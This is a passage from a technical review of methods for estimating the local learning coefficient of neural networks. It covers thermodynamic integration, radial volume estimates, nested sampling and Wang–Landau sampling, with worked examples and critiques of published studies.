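The rate depends only on the ratio, so the ladder should be geometric wherever the power law holds. The number of chains grows as √λ, and parameters that do not affect the loss do not increase this number. Setting up the ladder requires a rough estimate of λ. For this, Predescu and colleagues use the heat capacity, which in our notation is β²·Var_β(nL_n), the variance estimator of λ. They tested their approximation on a simulated cluster of 13 neon atoms.

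Nagata and Watanabe also relate the swap rate to the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the power law, this divergence is λ(R−1)²/R. It also equals the gap between the upper and lower rectangles that bound the free-energy integral over the same interval. A temperature ladder with frequent swaps therefore also keeps the integration error small, although integration alone needs far fewer temperatures.

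Replica exchange suits models with several separated minima, where a chain at low β can cross barriers and pass its position to chains at higher β. This can harm LLC estimates, because if a low-β chain leaves the neighbourhood of w*, swaps can bring distant points into every other chain. In the earlier example K = w₁²w₂⁴, starting at (0, ½), the estimate would drift towards the lower λ of the other axis sooner than without swaps. Replica exchange makes more sense when a single neighbourhood has narrow arms that are hard to explore, such as the cross formed by the minima of w₁²w₂².

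Each swap decision also requires computing the loss on the full data set. Swapping rarely would reduce this computation, but positions would then take a long time to travel along a ladder of 90 chains.

### Reducing the random error with gradients

Oates, Papamarkou and Girolami (2014), in *The controlled thermodynamic integral for Bayesian model comparison*, reduce the random error at each rung by adding a function whose mean is known to be zero. If π is the sampled density and P is a polynomial, integration by parts gives

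E[ΔP + ∇P·∇log π] = 0,

where ΔP is the sum of the second derivatives of P, provided π falls off fast enough. They choose the coefficients of P so that the added function cancels as much of the variation in the log-likelihood as possible.

The method can give an exact estimate on a degenerate loss. For K = w⁴ without a penalty, choosing P = w² gives the zero-mean function 2 − 8nβw⁴. Adding one eighth of this function to nβK gives 1/4, the value of λ, at every sample.

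Oates and colleagues used replica exchange with 51 temperatures on the fifth-power ladder and 1,000 iterations per temperature. The table compares plain thermodynamic integration with the version that uses quadratic polynomials, both with the variance-corrected trapezium rule:

| Test | Measure | Plain | With quadratic polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, three coefficients, known noise | Mean squared error of the log evidence | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
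| Diabetes models | Standard deviation of the difference in log evidence | 0.73 | 0.044 |
| Two models of a biochemical oscillator | Standard deviation of the difference in log evidence | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The first two rows come from 100 repeats and the third from ten. In the linear regression, the improvement was only a factor of about two with the uncorrected trapezium rule, because integration error dominated. The oscillator's posterior has many separate peaks, and no quadratic polynomial fits the log-likelihood across all of them. *Neural Control Variates for Variance Reduction* (2018) replaces the polynomial with a neural network and reports a larger reduction on the oscillator.

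Neither result carries over easily to LLC estimation in networks. A quadratic polynomial in 10,000 parameters has about 50 million coefficients, far more than a chain can determine. The added function also has mean zero only under the exact target, so it would bias the estimate if the sampler had step-size error or mini-batch heating.

### Use on neural networks

None of the network studies discussed so far estimates an LLC by thermodynamic integration. Those that sample at several temperatures instead fit a slope, extrapolate or compare the estimates. Other studies may have used thermodynamic integration.

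If mean-loss estimates at several temperatures are already available, we can compute the average over log β without further sampling. If they aren't, burn-in takes the most computation, because each additional temperature needs its own.

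## Measuring the volume directly with random directions

Most of the methods described so far need a chain that reaches equilibrium, and burn-in takes much of the computation. The radial method instead measures the volume V(ε) directly, by drawing random directions from w* and finding how far one can move in each before the excess loss reaches ε. It needs no gradients, temperature, step size or burn-in. But when the loss is degenerate, the estimated exponent tends towards d/2, the value for a nondegenerate minimum, whatever the true λ is.

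### From distances to a volume

Let u be a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions, and let r(u) be the distance from w* at which the excess loss first reaches ε. In polar coordinates, the volume between r and r + dr is proportional to r^(d−1)dr, so each direction contributes an amount proportional to r(u)^d. Averaging over directions gives

V = ω_d·E[r(u)^d], with ω_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(1 + d/2),

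where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball. A binary search along each direction finds r(u). Repeating the measurement at several thresholds gives a curve of log V against log ε, whose slope estimates λ.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used this formula in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to study why training tends to find networks that generalize. To create bad minima for comparison, they added a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples, a method they called "poisoning". On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network had a test accuracy of 97.1% and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. They defined the basin of a minimum as the set of nearby parameters with a loss below 0.1, and measured it along 3,000 random directions. Basins around good minima were at least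 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad minima.

Raising r to the power d turns small differences in radius into enormous differences in volume. For a network with 269,722 parameters, the size Huang and colleagues give for the same architecture in another experiment, a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume corresponds to a 9% difference in radius.

### Regions that can be reached in a straight line

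The formula counts a point only if the loss stays below the threshold along the whole straight line from w* to that point. A region is called star-shaped if this holds for every point in it. If the set of low-loss parameters curves, the radial method misses the points beyond the bend, and this alone can change the exponent.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) considers a model with two weights, x and y, whose output depends only on the product xy. It calculates the star-shaped area around a point on the curve xy = 1 when the product may deviate from 1 by at most s. For small s, this area is about 7.8·s^(3/2). With the loss K = (xy − 1)², the permitted deviation is s = √ε, so the area is proportional to ε^(3/4). The radial method would therefore return 3/4 even with infinitely many directions, but λ is 1/2 at this point because the loss rises quadratically across the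 curve and stays at zero along it.

### Directions that are almost never drawn

For the loss K = x² + y⁴, the region where K < ε does not bend, so the radial formula is exact. The true λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The region is about √ε wide along x and ε^(1/4) wide along y, or 0.0001 and 0.01 when ε = 10⁻⁸.

In a typical direction, x and y grow at similar rates and the x² term reaches the threshold first. Then r² is proportional to ε, and since d = 2, the estimated volume has slope 1. The y⁴ term matters only in directions within about ε^(1/4) radians of the y axis. There r² is about ε^(1/2), and multiplying by the width of the wedge gives ε^(3/4), the correct power. About half of the area lies within ε^(1/4) radians of the axis at every small threshold, but the chance of drawing a direction there keeps falling:

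| ε | True area | Area implied by the median direction | Directions inside the wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 16 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 157 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 15,700 |

A few thousand random directions are enough at ε = 10⁻⁸ with two parameters, but no feasible number is enough with many parameters. Suppose 500 parameters enter the loss as squares and another 500 as fourth powers, so λ = 250 + 125 = 375. Every random direction spreads its length over all 1,000 parameters, so even at ε = 1 the fourth powers contribute less than 1% of the loss along a typical direction. Then r is proportional to √ε, r^1000 is proportional to ε^500, and the estimated exponent is 500 instead of 375.

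The same happens near any minimum whose Hessian H is not zero. Along a typical direction, the loss is about ½r²·tr(H)/d, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures, and so

r² ≈ 2εd/tr(H).

Raising r to the power d gives a slope of d/2, where d includes parameters that have no effect on the loss. The formula also shows that, without further correction, the radial method mostly measures the average curvature, which does not determine λ.

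### Why more samples do not help

For a quadratic loss, random directions give the correct slope, d/2, but can greatly underestimate the volume. With 1,000 parameters, half with curvature 10⁴ and half with curvature 1, the true volume depends on the geometric mean of the curvatures, which is 100, while the radius along a typical direction depends on their arithmetic mean, about 5,000. A typical direction therefore gives a volume that is too small by a factor of about 10^850. Most of the volume lies along directions with only about a ten-thousandth of their squared length in the steep half of the parameters, and the probability of drawing one is about 10^(−850).

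*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) analyses this failure. The average of r^d is an unbiased estimate of the star-shaped volume, but nearly all of its expected value comes from extremely rare samples. In practice the estimate is close to the largest sample drawn, and its logarithm is much too low.

The spread of the samples gives little warning. In the example above, the estimates from single directions have a standard deviation of only about 10 orders of magnitude, although they are 850 orders too low. (The formula that Scherlis and Belrose print for the variance of the log-estimate contains d³ where the algebra gives d², so it would predict about 300 orders here.)

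However, the estimate is very unlikely to be much too high. It is non-negative and unbiased, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^(−m). It can therefore serve as a lower bound on the volume. A lower bound does not help with the exponent, because the exponent is a slope computed from the difference between two log-volumes, and bounding both from below does not bound their difference.

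### Importance sampling with a preconditioner

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by drawing flatter directions more often. They multiply each random unit vector u by a positive definite matrix P with determinant 1, giving v = Pu, and measure the radius r along v. Dividing r^d by ‖v‖^d corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimate stays unbiased. This is equivalent to changing coordinates so that the region becomes rounder. If the region is an ellipsoid and P is proportional to H^(−1/2), the estimate from any single direction equals the exact volume.

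Their method also measures different quantities from that of Huang and colleagues. The neighbourhood is the largest star-shaped region around an "anchor" network in which a cost function stays below ε, and its size is the "local volume". They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the cost function, which measures how far the perturbed network's output probabilities differ from the anchor's, averaged over a set of inputs. Because this divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, the method works on a partly trained network, where the excess loss can be negative and SGLD needs a localizing term.

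They also measure the neighbourhood's volume as the probability that randomly initialized weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian, would land in it. They do this because the ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, some pixels were blank in every evaluation image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

They tested three networks, with a default threshold of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural) and 100 directions:

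| Network | Parameters | Data for the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts, 10,926 tokens |

They compared several preconditioners on the smallest network, using 3,000 directions. The full Hessian was hardly better than no preconditioner, which surprised them. Its diagonal did much better, as did the running averages of squared gradients that Adam stores during training. The experiments on the two larger networks used these averages because they need no extra computation.

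Scherlis and Belrose show the size of the correction mainly in plots, but they describe the uncorrected estimate as typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. On the larger networks, the preconditioned estimates were several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected ones, so drawing more directions would not have closed the gap. For Pythia, the increase was modest compared with the total, and the two estimates followed parallel curves throughout training. Nobody knows how much volume is still missing. EleutherAI warns of dramatic underestimates in the documentation for *Tyche* (2024), its software for the method.

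For the fully trained Pythia model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or almost 12 orders of magnitude per parameter. The size of the neighbourhood can hardly account for all of this, since changing each weight by one part in 10¹² would have no effect in single-precision arithmetic. Much of it probably comes from the position of the trained weights, which lie far outside the range that is likely at initialization. Local volume can therefore fall during training because the weights grow, even if the neighbourhood keeps its shape, whereas the position of the anchor has no effect on λ.

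### The exponent that Scherlis and Belrose observed

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold ε, the slope of log-volume against log ε was consistent with d/2 for Pythia, and for ConvNeXt between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. They note that published LLC estimates are always below d/2, and suggest that the difference may arise because the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian measure cuts off flat directions.

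Neither reason is convincing. If the anchor matches the distribution that generated the data, its KL divergence from another network equals that network's excess loss, so the two are equally degenerate. The Gaussian measure should lower the slope, because a parameter with no effect contributes the same factor to the volume at every threshold.

The choice of directions explains the result better. If the cost is quadratic along every sampled direction, each radius is proportional to √ε and the estimated volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). A fixed preconditioner changes the constant of proportionality but not the exponent.

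Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with 256 input weights, but the evaluation texts contained at most 10,926 different tokens. At least 10 million input weights therefore had no effect on the KL divergence. The true exponent cannot exceed half the number of remaining weights, or about 10.5 million, whereas d/2 is 15.5 million. If the perturbations covered the whole model, the measured slope must be an artefact of the sampling.

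Adjusting the preconditioner P for each threshold could reduce this artefact. For K = x² + y⁴, the region is 10 times as long as it is wide at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 100 times at ε = 10⁻⁸. If P stretches the directions by these ratios, the region has the same shape at every threshold in the new coordinates, and even a few directions give the correct slope of 3/4.

The diagonal preconditioner of Scherlis and Belrose divides by √|h| + a, where h is a parameter's curvature and a is a stabilizing constant. Since y has no curvature, a alone determines how far P stretches it, and the best value in this example is about 0.16 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.014 at ε = 10⁻⁸. The lower-bound property makes tuning simple, because one can choose the a that gives the largest volume, as Scherlis and Belrose did for each preconditioner. They found that preconditioning began to fail at very high thresholds and that raising a counteracted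 this, as one would expect from the example. Retuning at every threshold might therefore improve the exponent, but it would not help with curved valleys or with flat directions that mix many parameters.

### How much computation the method saves

Scherlis and Belrose claim that a few samples give a reasonable estimate of the local volume, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to reach equilibrium. They did not run an LLC estimator for comparison, and their claim is about estimating a volume, not an exponent such as the LLC.

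The saving also depends on how much data the loss is evaluated on. If each binary search takes 20 steps, 100 directions require 2,000 passes over the data, which is quick for 20 short texts. Fan and colleagues use 500 directions and evaluate the loss at 100 distances along each, for a total of 50,000 passes. On 60,000 training images that is 3 billion evaluations, compared with 25 million for a run in the deep linear benchmark. Even though it needs no gradients, the radial method would take roughly 40 times as much computation.

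The radius must also be measured precisely, because any relative error in it is raised to the power d. Tyche's target is a KL divergence within 10% of the chosen threshold. With 31 million parameters and a quadratic cost, a 10% error in the threshold changes the volume by about 640,000 orders of magnitude. This is only 0.2% of the log-volume for Pythia, but it could matter when comparing two similar checkpoints.

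### A volume at one threshold is not an exponent

Even a perfect measurement of V(ε) at one threshold does not determine λ, because it cannot separate λ from the constant c in the volume law. This constant depends on the curvature and the units of the weights, and it causes the same difficulty in the full free energy.

Volume and LLC can therefore rank two minima differently. The volume where the loss is below the threshold ε is 2ε^(1/2) for K = w² and 0.02ε^(1/4) for K = 10⁸w⁴. The second loss is more degenerate, with λ = 1/4 instead of 1/2, but its volume is smaller at every threshold above 10⁻⁸. At ε = 0.01, the volumes are 0.2 and about 0.006.

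Scherlis and Belrose want to measure the volume itself over the full range of thresholds, not only its behaviour as ε goes to zero. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn how likely random weights are to produce a certain behaviour. They found that a poisoned ConvNeXt network had a smaller local volume than a normal one at the end of training, even on data where the two behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps into training.

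### Current use and the case for a biased measure

Fan and colleagues use the method to ask why more training data improves generalization. They measure each network's volume using the loss on the same small data set, so that only the minima differ. When this set was 60 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks trained only on those images had larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, but their test accuracy was 67.5% compared with 97.7%. In modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily while a network learned to generalize.

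They acknowledge that the measure covers only a star-shaped region, that the largest radius dominates the average, and that rescaling the layers of a network can change the result. They defend it by arguing that the differences between minima are larger than the numerical errors, that the measure is easy to compute, and that a local volume may be more informative than the full volume, which is often infinite.

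Even a large difference between two estimates doesn't show that the true volumes differ in the same way, because the bias depends on the shape of the region. In the example with 1,000 parameters and curvatures of 10⁴ and 1, setting every curvature to 100 leaves the true volume unchanged but raises the typical estimate by 850 orders of magnitude. Setting every curvature to 200 would make the true volume 150 orders of magnitude smaller than in the original example, but the typical estimate about 700 orders larger.

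Fan and colleagues also repeated their measurements with 50 directions instead of 500 and found the same trends, so the estimates are reproducible. But both samples are far too small to include the rare directions that hold most of the volume. Their plots of individual radii are stronger evidence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random perturbations could move farther from the small-data minima than from the full-data ones, whether compared by largest, average or smallest distance. The small-data minima are therefore flatter along random directions, regardless of their true volumes.

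Their answer to the rescaling problem is less general. In the model with the product xy, multiplying x by a number and dividing y by the same number leaves the star-shaped area unchanged, because this transformation preserves areas and keeps straight lines straight. They leave open whether the result holds in higher dimensions, and it generally does not when the layers differ in size. In a network like their MNIST model, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but increases the volume by about 50,600 orders of magnitude, because the first layer has many more parameters. In most experiments they avoid this problem by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weights it changes, which is called filter normalization.

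Some of their results depend strongly on such choices. The largest radius falls as a power of the number of training examples. For the MNIST network, the exponent is −0.18 at a loss threshold of 0.1, −0.26 at a threshold of 0.01, and −0.09 at 0.1 without filter normalization. If the loss were quadratic and started from zero, lowering the threshold would shrink every radius by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged. Setting the threshold on the loss itself instead of the excess loss may partly explain why the exponent changes with the threshold, since a network whose training loss is already close to 0.01 can be perturbed only slightly before it exceeds that threshold.

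Attempts to use local volume as a practical measure of complexity have been disappointing. EleutherAI, the research group behind Tyche, trained networks on modular addition and found that volume did not predict how they learned. Networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes, but one kind generalized more often. EleutherAI later tested local volume as a way to detect unusual inputs to a model. Its best score was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a method based on the model's activations reached 0.76. The group had no plans to continue this research.

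### No direct comparison with LLC estimates

No published study appears to have measured both radial volumes and LLCs on the same networks. Scherlis and Belrose compare their slopes only with LLC results for other models. They propose testing their volume estimates against more accurate ones obtained with SGLD and thermodynamic integration. EleutherAI began writing software for this.

Deep linear networks would allow a quicker test. In the earlier two-layer example with 20,000 parameters and λ = 4,200, the radial method without preconditioning should return a slope close to 10,000. Repeating the measurement with a preconditioner tuned separately at each threshold would show how much closer to λ importance sampling can bring the slope.

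## Nested sampling and energy histograms

Nested sampling shrinks the region in many small steps, rather than measuring it along straight lines as the radial method does. Each step removes a known fraction of the volume on average, whatever the region's shape, and the recorded losses and volumes give λ without a temperature. However, the method needs very many draws from a region that is hard to sample, and apparently nobody has yet used it to estimate an LLC.

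### How the volume shrinks

John Skilling proposed nested sampling in 2004 as a way to compute the evidence for a model, according to *Deep Learning and genetic algorithms for cosmological Bayesian inference speed-up* (2024). For the LLC, one first chooses a starting region, such as a ball around w*. The steps, adapted from the summary in *O Mirror, Where Art Thou?* (2026), are then:

1. Draw N "live points" uniformly from the starting region.
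2. Find the live point with the highest excess loss and record that loss.
3. Replace the point with a new one, drawn uniformly from the part of the region where the excess loss is below the recorded value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

For a parameter drawn uniformly from the current region, the fraction of the region's volume with lower loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The worst live point has the largest of N such fractions, and minus the logarithm of that fraction follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. Each replacement therefore multiplies the volume by about exp(−1/N), or 0.99 when N = 100.

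Skilling's method sums likelihood times volume along this record to get the evidence. The record alone is enough to estimate λ, because the volume law makes λ the slope of log volume against log excess loss.

### Running it on w⁴

For K = w⁴ on the interval [−1, 1] with N = 100, a typical run goes as follows:

| Replacements | Remaining volume | Excess loss of the worst point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
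| 100 | 0.74 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 300 | 0.10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every hundred replacements lower log V by 1 and log K by 4, so the slope is 1/4, the correct value of λ.

The estimate reduces to a count. If lowering the excess loss by a factor R takes M replacements, then log V has fallen by about M/N, and

λ̂ = M/(N log R).

With 100 live points, reducing the excess loss by a factor of 1,000 takes about 173 replacements. Since ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, the estimated learning coefficient is 173/(100 × 6.91) = 0.25. Counting replacements is better than fitting a line by ordinary least squares, because the errors in log V accumulate from one step to the next.

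### Reading the slope at different scales

One run gives the slope at every scale it passes through, whereas a tempered posterior samples mostly around one excess loss. This makes it possible to see where the power law breaks down. For K = w⁴, random differences between the training loss and the population loss can add a term of order w²/√n. With a million data points, the excess training loss might be w⁴ + 0.001w², which has these exact slopes:

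| Excess loss | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.495 |

The population loss has λ = 1/4, but the slope approaches 1/2, the value for a parabola, below an excess loss of about 1/n. At the usual temperature, the sampler draws points with an excess loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, in the middle of this transition. The slope above that scale is the better estimate of λ, although a multiplicity above 1 still biases it.

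The slope estimate, like the mean-loss estimator, is sensitive to error in the reference loss L_n(w*). If L_n(w*) is too high by δ, the slope at a measured excess loss K is λK/(K + δ), which equals λ/2 at K = δ. A curve that flattens towards low K can therefore mean that w* is not a minimum.

The usual rule for ending a run is a poor choice for this purpose. *Deep Learning and genetic algorithms for cosmological Bayesian inference speed-up* uses this rule, which ends the run when only a small fraction of the evidence remains. With a limit of 1%, β = 1 and a million data points, a run on a pure power law with λ = 1/4 would continue to an excess loss of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, far below the scale at which data noise takes over. With λ = 1,000, it would stop at about 9 × 10⁻⁴. Fixing the range of excess loss in advance is simpler. The run can also start at the top of that range, since only ratios of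 volumes matter.

### Cost and error

Under a pure power law, log V falls by λ log R while the excess loss falls by a factor R. Each replacement lowers log V by 1/N on average, so the expected number of replacements is

N·λ·log R.

The steps in log V are independent and exponential, so the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Dividing its standard deviation by N log R gives the standard error of λ̂:

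√(λ/(N log R)).

For w⁴ with N = 100 and R = 1,000, the standard error is 0.019. For λ = 1,000 with the same N and R, the run takes about 690,000 replacements and the standard error is 1.2. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) describes the same trade-off for the evidence, with running time proportional to N and error proportional to 1/√N.

The mean-loss estimator reaches the same standard error with N log R independent samples (691 in this example), so nested sampling needs λ times as many draws. When λ is large, nearly all the volume below a threshold lies just beneath it, so each new point typically has an excess loss only about a fraction 1/λ lower than the threshold's.

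The relative standard error of the λ estimate is one over the square root of the number of replacements, so a 1% error always takes 10,000 replacements. With λ = 1,000 and N = 100, that many replacements lower the excess loss by only about 10%, which is enough to estimate λ at one scale but not to plot a curve across scales.

Numerical precision also becomes a problem. With λ = 1,000 and N = 100, successive recorded values differ by about one part in 100,000. At an excess loss of 10⁻³, the difference is 10⁻⁸, which single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve when the loss is near 1, so the code needs double precision. It also needs to compute the loss on the full data set, because mini-batch noise would change the order of the live points.

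### Why the constrained draw is hard

The formulas assume that each replacement is an independent, uniform draw from the region below the threshold. *Accelerated Bayesian inference using deep learning* (2019) calls producing such draws the main difficulty with nested sampling. The simplest method is to draw from the whole starting region until a point satisfies the constraint, but *BAMBI* (2011) notes that this can become very inefficient as the permitted volume shrinks. After a thousand replacements with N = 100, about one draw in 22,000 would succeed.

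MultiNest, a widely used program, draws from ellipsoids around the live points instead. This works well when the region is roughly ellipsoidal, but degenerate regions often aren't. For K = w₁²w₂² on the square [−1, 1]², the region is a cross, and a single ellipse around it also contains most of the square. About 1% of the draws fall in the region when the excess loss limit is 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 53,000 when it is 10⁻¹². Several thin ellipses would fit the arms of the cross better, but a network can have curved valleys in thousands of dimensions, which are harder to cover this way.

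PolyChord, another program, uses slice sampling. It picks a line through an existing point and draws a new point from the part of the line inside the region. A random line rarely runs along a narrow arm. Halfway along one arm of the cross, at an excess loss of 10⁻⁸, the region is 4 × 10⁻⁴ wide. A line stays inside for a distance of 0.1 only if it is within about 0.004 radians of the arm's direction, which is true of about one random line in 400. PolyChord also rescales the space using the covariance of the live points, but this fails on the cross for the same reason a constant preconditioner does.

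In high dimension, each draw takes many steps even without degeneracy. If the region is a ball in d dimensions, a random walk with the best step size takes about 1.5d steps to become roughly independent of its starting point. With 2,000 quadratic directions, so that λ = 1,000, each draw takes about 3,000 steps. The 690,000 replacements would then need about two billion evaluations of the loss on the full data set, whereas a mini-batch run in the deep linear benchmark goes through the data 25 times. *Evidence Networks* (2023) limited PolyChord to 10⁸ likelihood evaluations, and in high-dimensional problems a neural network trained on simulated data still compared models more accurately.

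A sampler that moves in straight lines and reflects off the boundary can explore faster than a random walk. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Model Comparison in Cosmology with GPU-accelerated Nested Sampling* (2025) uses a slice sampler designed to run many moves in parallel on a GPU. Parallel moves shorten the running time but do not reduce the total computation.

Draws that are not independent can also bias the result. A practical sampler starts each new point from a copy of a surviving one. With N = 100, all the live points descend from a single ancestor after about 10,000 replacements, and the run for λ = 1,000 is 69 times as long. If the moves cannot pass between two parts of the region, one part loses all its live points by chance, and the slope describes only the other part.

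A histogram of ranks gives a simple but incomplete check on the draws. If each new point is drawn uniformly from the region below the loss threshold, its loss is equally likely to take any rank among the live points, so the histogram should be flat. But the histogram can also be flat when the points never leave one arm of the cross.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Statistical physicists often estimate the density of states, the volume of configurations at each energy. If the energy is the excess loss, the density of states is the derivative of V(ε), and under the power law it is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Wang–Landau sampling, published in 2001, estimates this density by adjusting its sampling weights so that it visits every loss level equally often.

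The algorithm divides the loss into bins and keeps a running estimate g of the volume in each. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe essentially the same procedure:

1. Set g = 1 in every bin and choose a factor f, usually e.
2. Propose a random change to the parameters. Accept it with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the estimates for the current and proposed bins.
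3. Multiply g by f in the bin where the walk now is, and add one visit to that bin's histogram.
4. When the histogram is nearly flat, for example when every bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits, replace f with √f and clear the histogram.
5. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Multiplying a bin's g each time the walk visits it makes the walk less likely to return there, which pushes it towards rare, low-loss parameters. If g were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time in every bin. The result gives volumes only up to a common factor, which does not affect a slope.

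One would read λ from the slope at the low-loss end of a plot of log g against log excess loss. The slope is λ − 1 if the bins have equal width in the loss, and λ if they have equal width in log excess loss, because each bin's volume is then proportional to ε^λ. Confusing the two causes an error of 1, which is negligible for λ = 1,000 but could turn 1/4 into −3/4.

A large λ requires many narrow bins. Within a bin, the walk is uniform over volume, so it stays near the top edge, where most of the volume is. If the bins are much wider than 1/λ in log loss, the walk almost never reaches the next one down. With λ = 1,000 and bins of width 1/λ, covering a factor of 1,000 in excess loss takes about 6,900 bins. A random walk needs roughly the square of that number of moves, 48 million, to cross them once.

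Using gradients avoids the need for such narrow bins. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, use Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, in which the parameters move like particles with momentum and friction. Let S be the logarithm of the volume in a bin of log training loss L. Leaving aside test accuracy, which they also track, the force on the parameters is

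−(∂S/∂ log L)·∇log L.

If the power law holds and the lowest loss is zero, the derivative ∂S/∂ log L is λ. The force is then −(λ/L)∇L, the same as in a tempered posterior with nβ = λ/L. The effective temperature therefore falls with the loss, and the simulation computes an estimate of λ at every step.

### What these methods have found in neural networks

*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* ran nested sampling with 1,000 live points on small networks and compared the evidence with the test loss. Among 45 networks with hidden layers, those with variable hyperparameters were clearly separated from those with fixed hyperparameters and performed better. Anyone who kept the discarded points from such runs could calculate a slope without further sampling, but it would describe the whole prior, not the neighbourhood of one trained network.

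A related method measures the volume of low-loss parameters at each distance from a trained reference solution. According to *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), Bae and Jeong did this with sequential Monte Carlo, which also moves a population of points through a series of distributions, and related the volume to the complexity of the data set.

Wang–Landau studies of networks have mostly tested whether parameters that generalize well occupy more volume than those that do not. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) sampled small ReLU networks that classify points on two spiral arms, using 40 training points. Sampling took 32 billion trial moves per data set. Zhang compared the sampled networks with ordinarily trained ones at sizes between 116 and 258 parameters. At the same training loss, typical parameters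 had test accuracies of 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for trained networks.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses molecular dynamics to extend this to networks with up to a million parameters, and again finds that high-volume states usually generalize better than trained ones. Zhang and colleagues then studied one-layer transformers that learn modular arithmetic. They found no drop in volume between states that memorize and states that generalize, which they take as evidence that grokking is not a first-order phase transition. Ge Zhang is an author of all three studies, so they are not independent.

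Pakman and colleagues studied networks with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights (−1 or 1). With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image was 28.5% for their basic network, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 images, these accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. To make sampling feasible, they considered only parameters with at most five training errors and split the range of test accuracies among four or six walkers, which occasionally exchanged positions. The longest run still took 645 hours and nearly a billion moves per walker.

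Mele and colleagues computed how many binary weight settings give each possible number of training errors, for networks with at most one hidden layer. For a single-layer network with random data, the counts followed a bell curve centred on 50% errors. For images of the digits 0 and 1, the curve had a different shape, and making one digit more common moved its peak away from 50%.

Some Wang–Landau papers on networks do not sample parameters. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) varies the inputs of a trained network, and *Ising models of deep neural networks* (2022) samples the states of a magnetic model built from the weights.

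### Why none of these results gives λ

None of these studies appears to report a learning coefficient. One would not make sense in the settings studied by Mele and colleagues and Pakman and colleagues, because a count of errors cannot approach zero continuously and binary weights have no small neighbourhoods.

The studies with continuous weights are closer, but their low-loss slopes would still not be LLCs, because they use the training loss instead of the excess loss above a particular minimum and measure volume over a large region of parameter space. Zhang, for example, limits every weight to a fixed interval. When a network classifies all its training data correctly, larger weights usually lower the loss further, so the lowest loss lies on the boundary of the permitted region. If the loss rises linearly away from that boundary, that direction contributes 1 to the exponent, instead of the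 ½ from a quadratic minimum.

An older method comes closest to measuring a local density of states. In *Mapping Energy Landscapes of Non-Convex Learning Problems*, Pavlovskaia, Tu and Zhu (2014) applied a version of Wang–Landau sampling to clustering problems, including a mixture of four normal distributions with 11 parameters. They ran gradient descent from each sample to find which minimum it reached, and so estimated the volume of each basin at each energy level. Plotting a basin's total volume below each level against the energy above its minimum would give λ for that basin. But their equal-width energy bins leave few points at the low end, where the slope matters most. Flat valleys also produce many false minima, because descent stops at different points along the same valley. The method merges two minima if they are very close or if no barrier lies on the straight line between them,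 but minima in a curved valley could fail both tests.

Nested sampling and Wang–Landau sampling have been derived as ways to estimate an LLC, but not tested. Polynomials in two variables would be a good first test, because the algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives their exact λ. If λ = 1/2, nested sampling with 1,000 live points takes about 6,900 replacements to reduce the excess loss by a factor of a million, and it estimates λ with a standard error of 0.006. In two dimensions, simple rejection sampling is fast enough to provide exact constrained draws.

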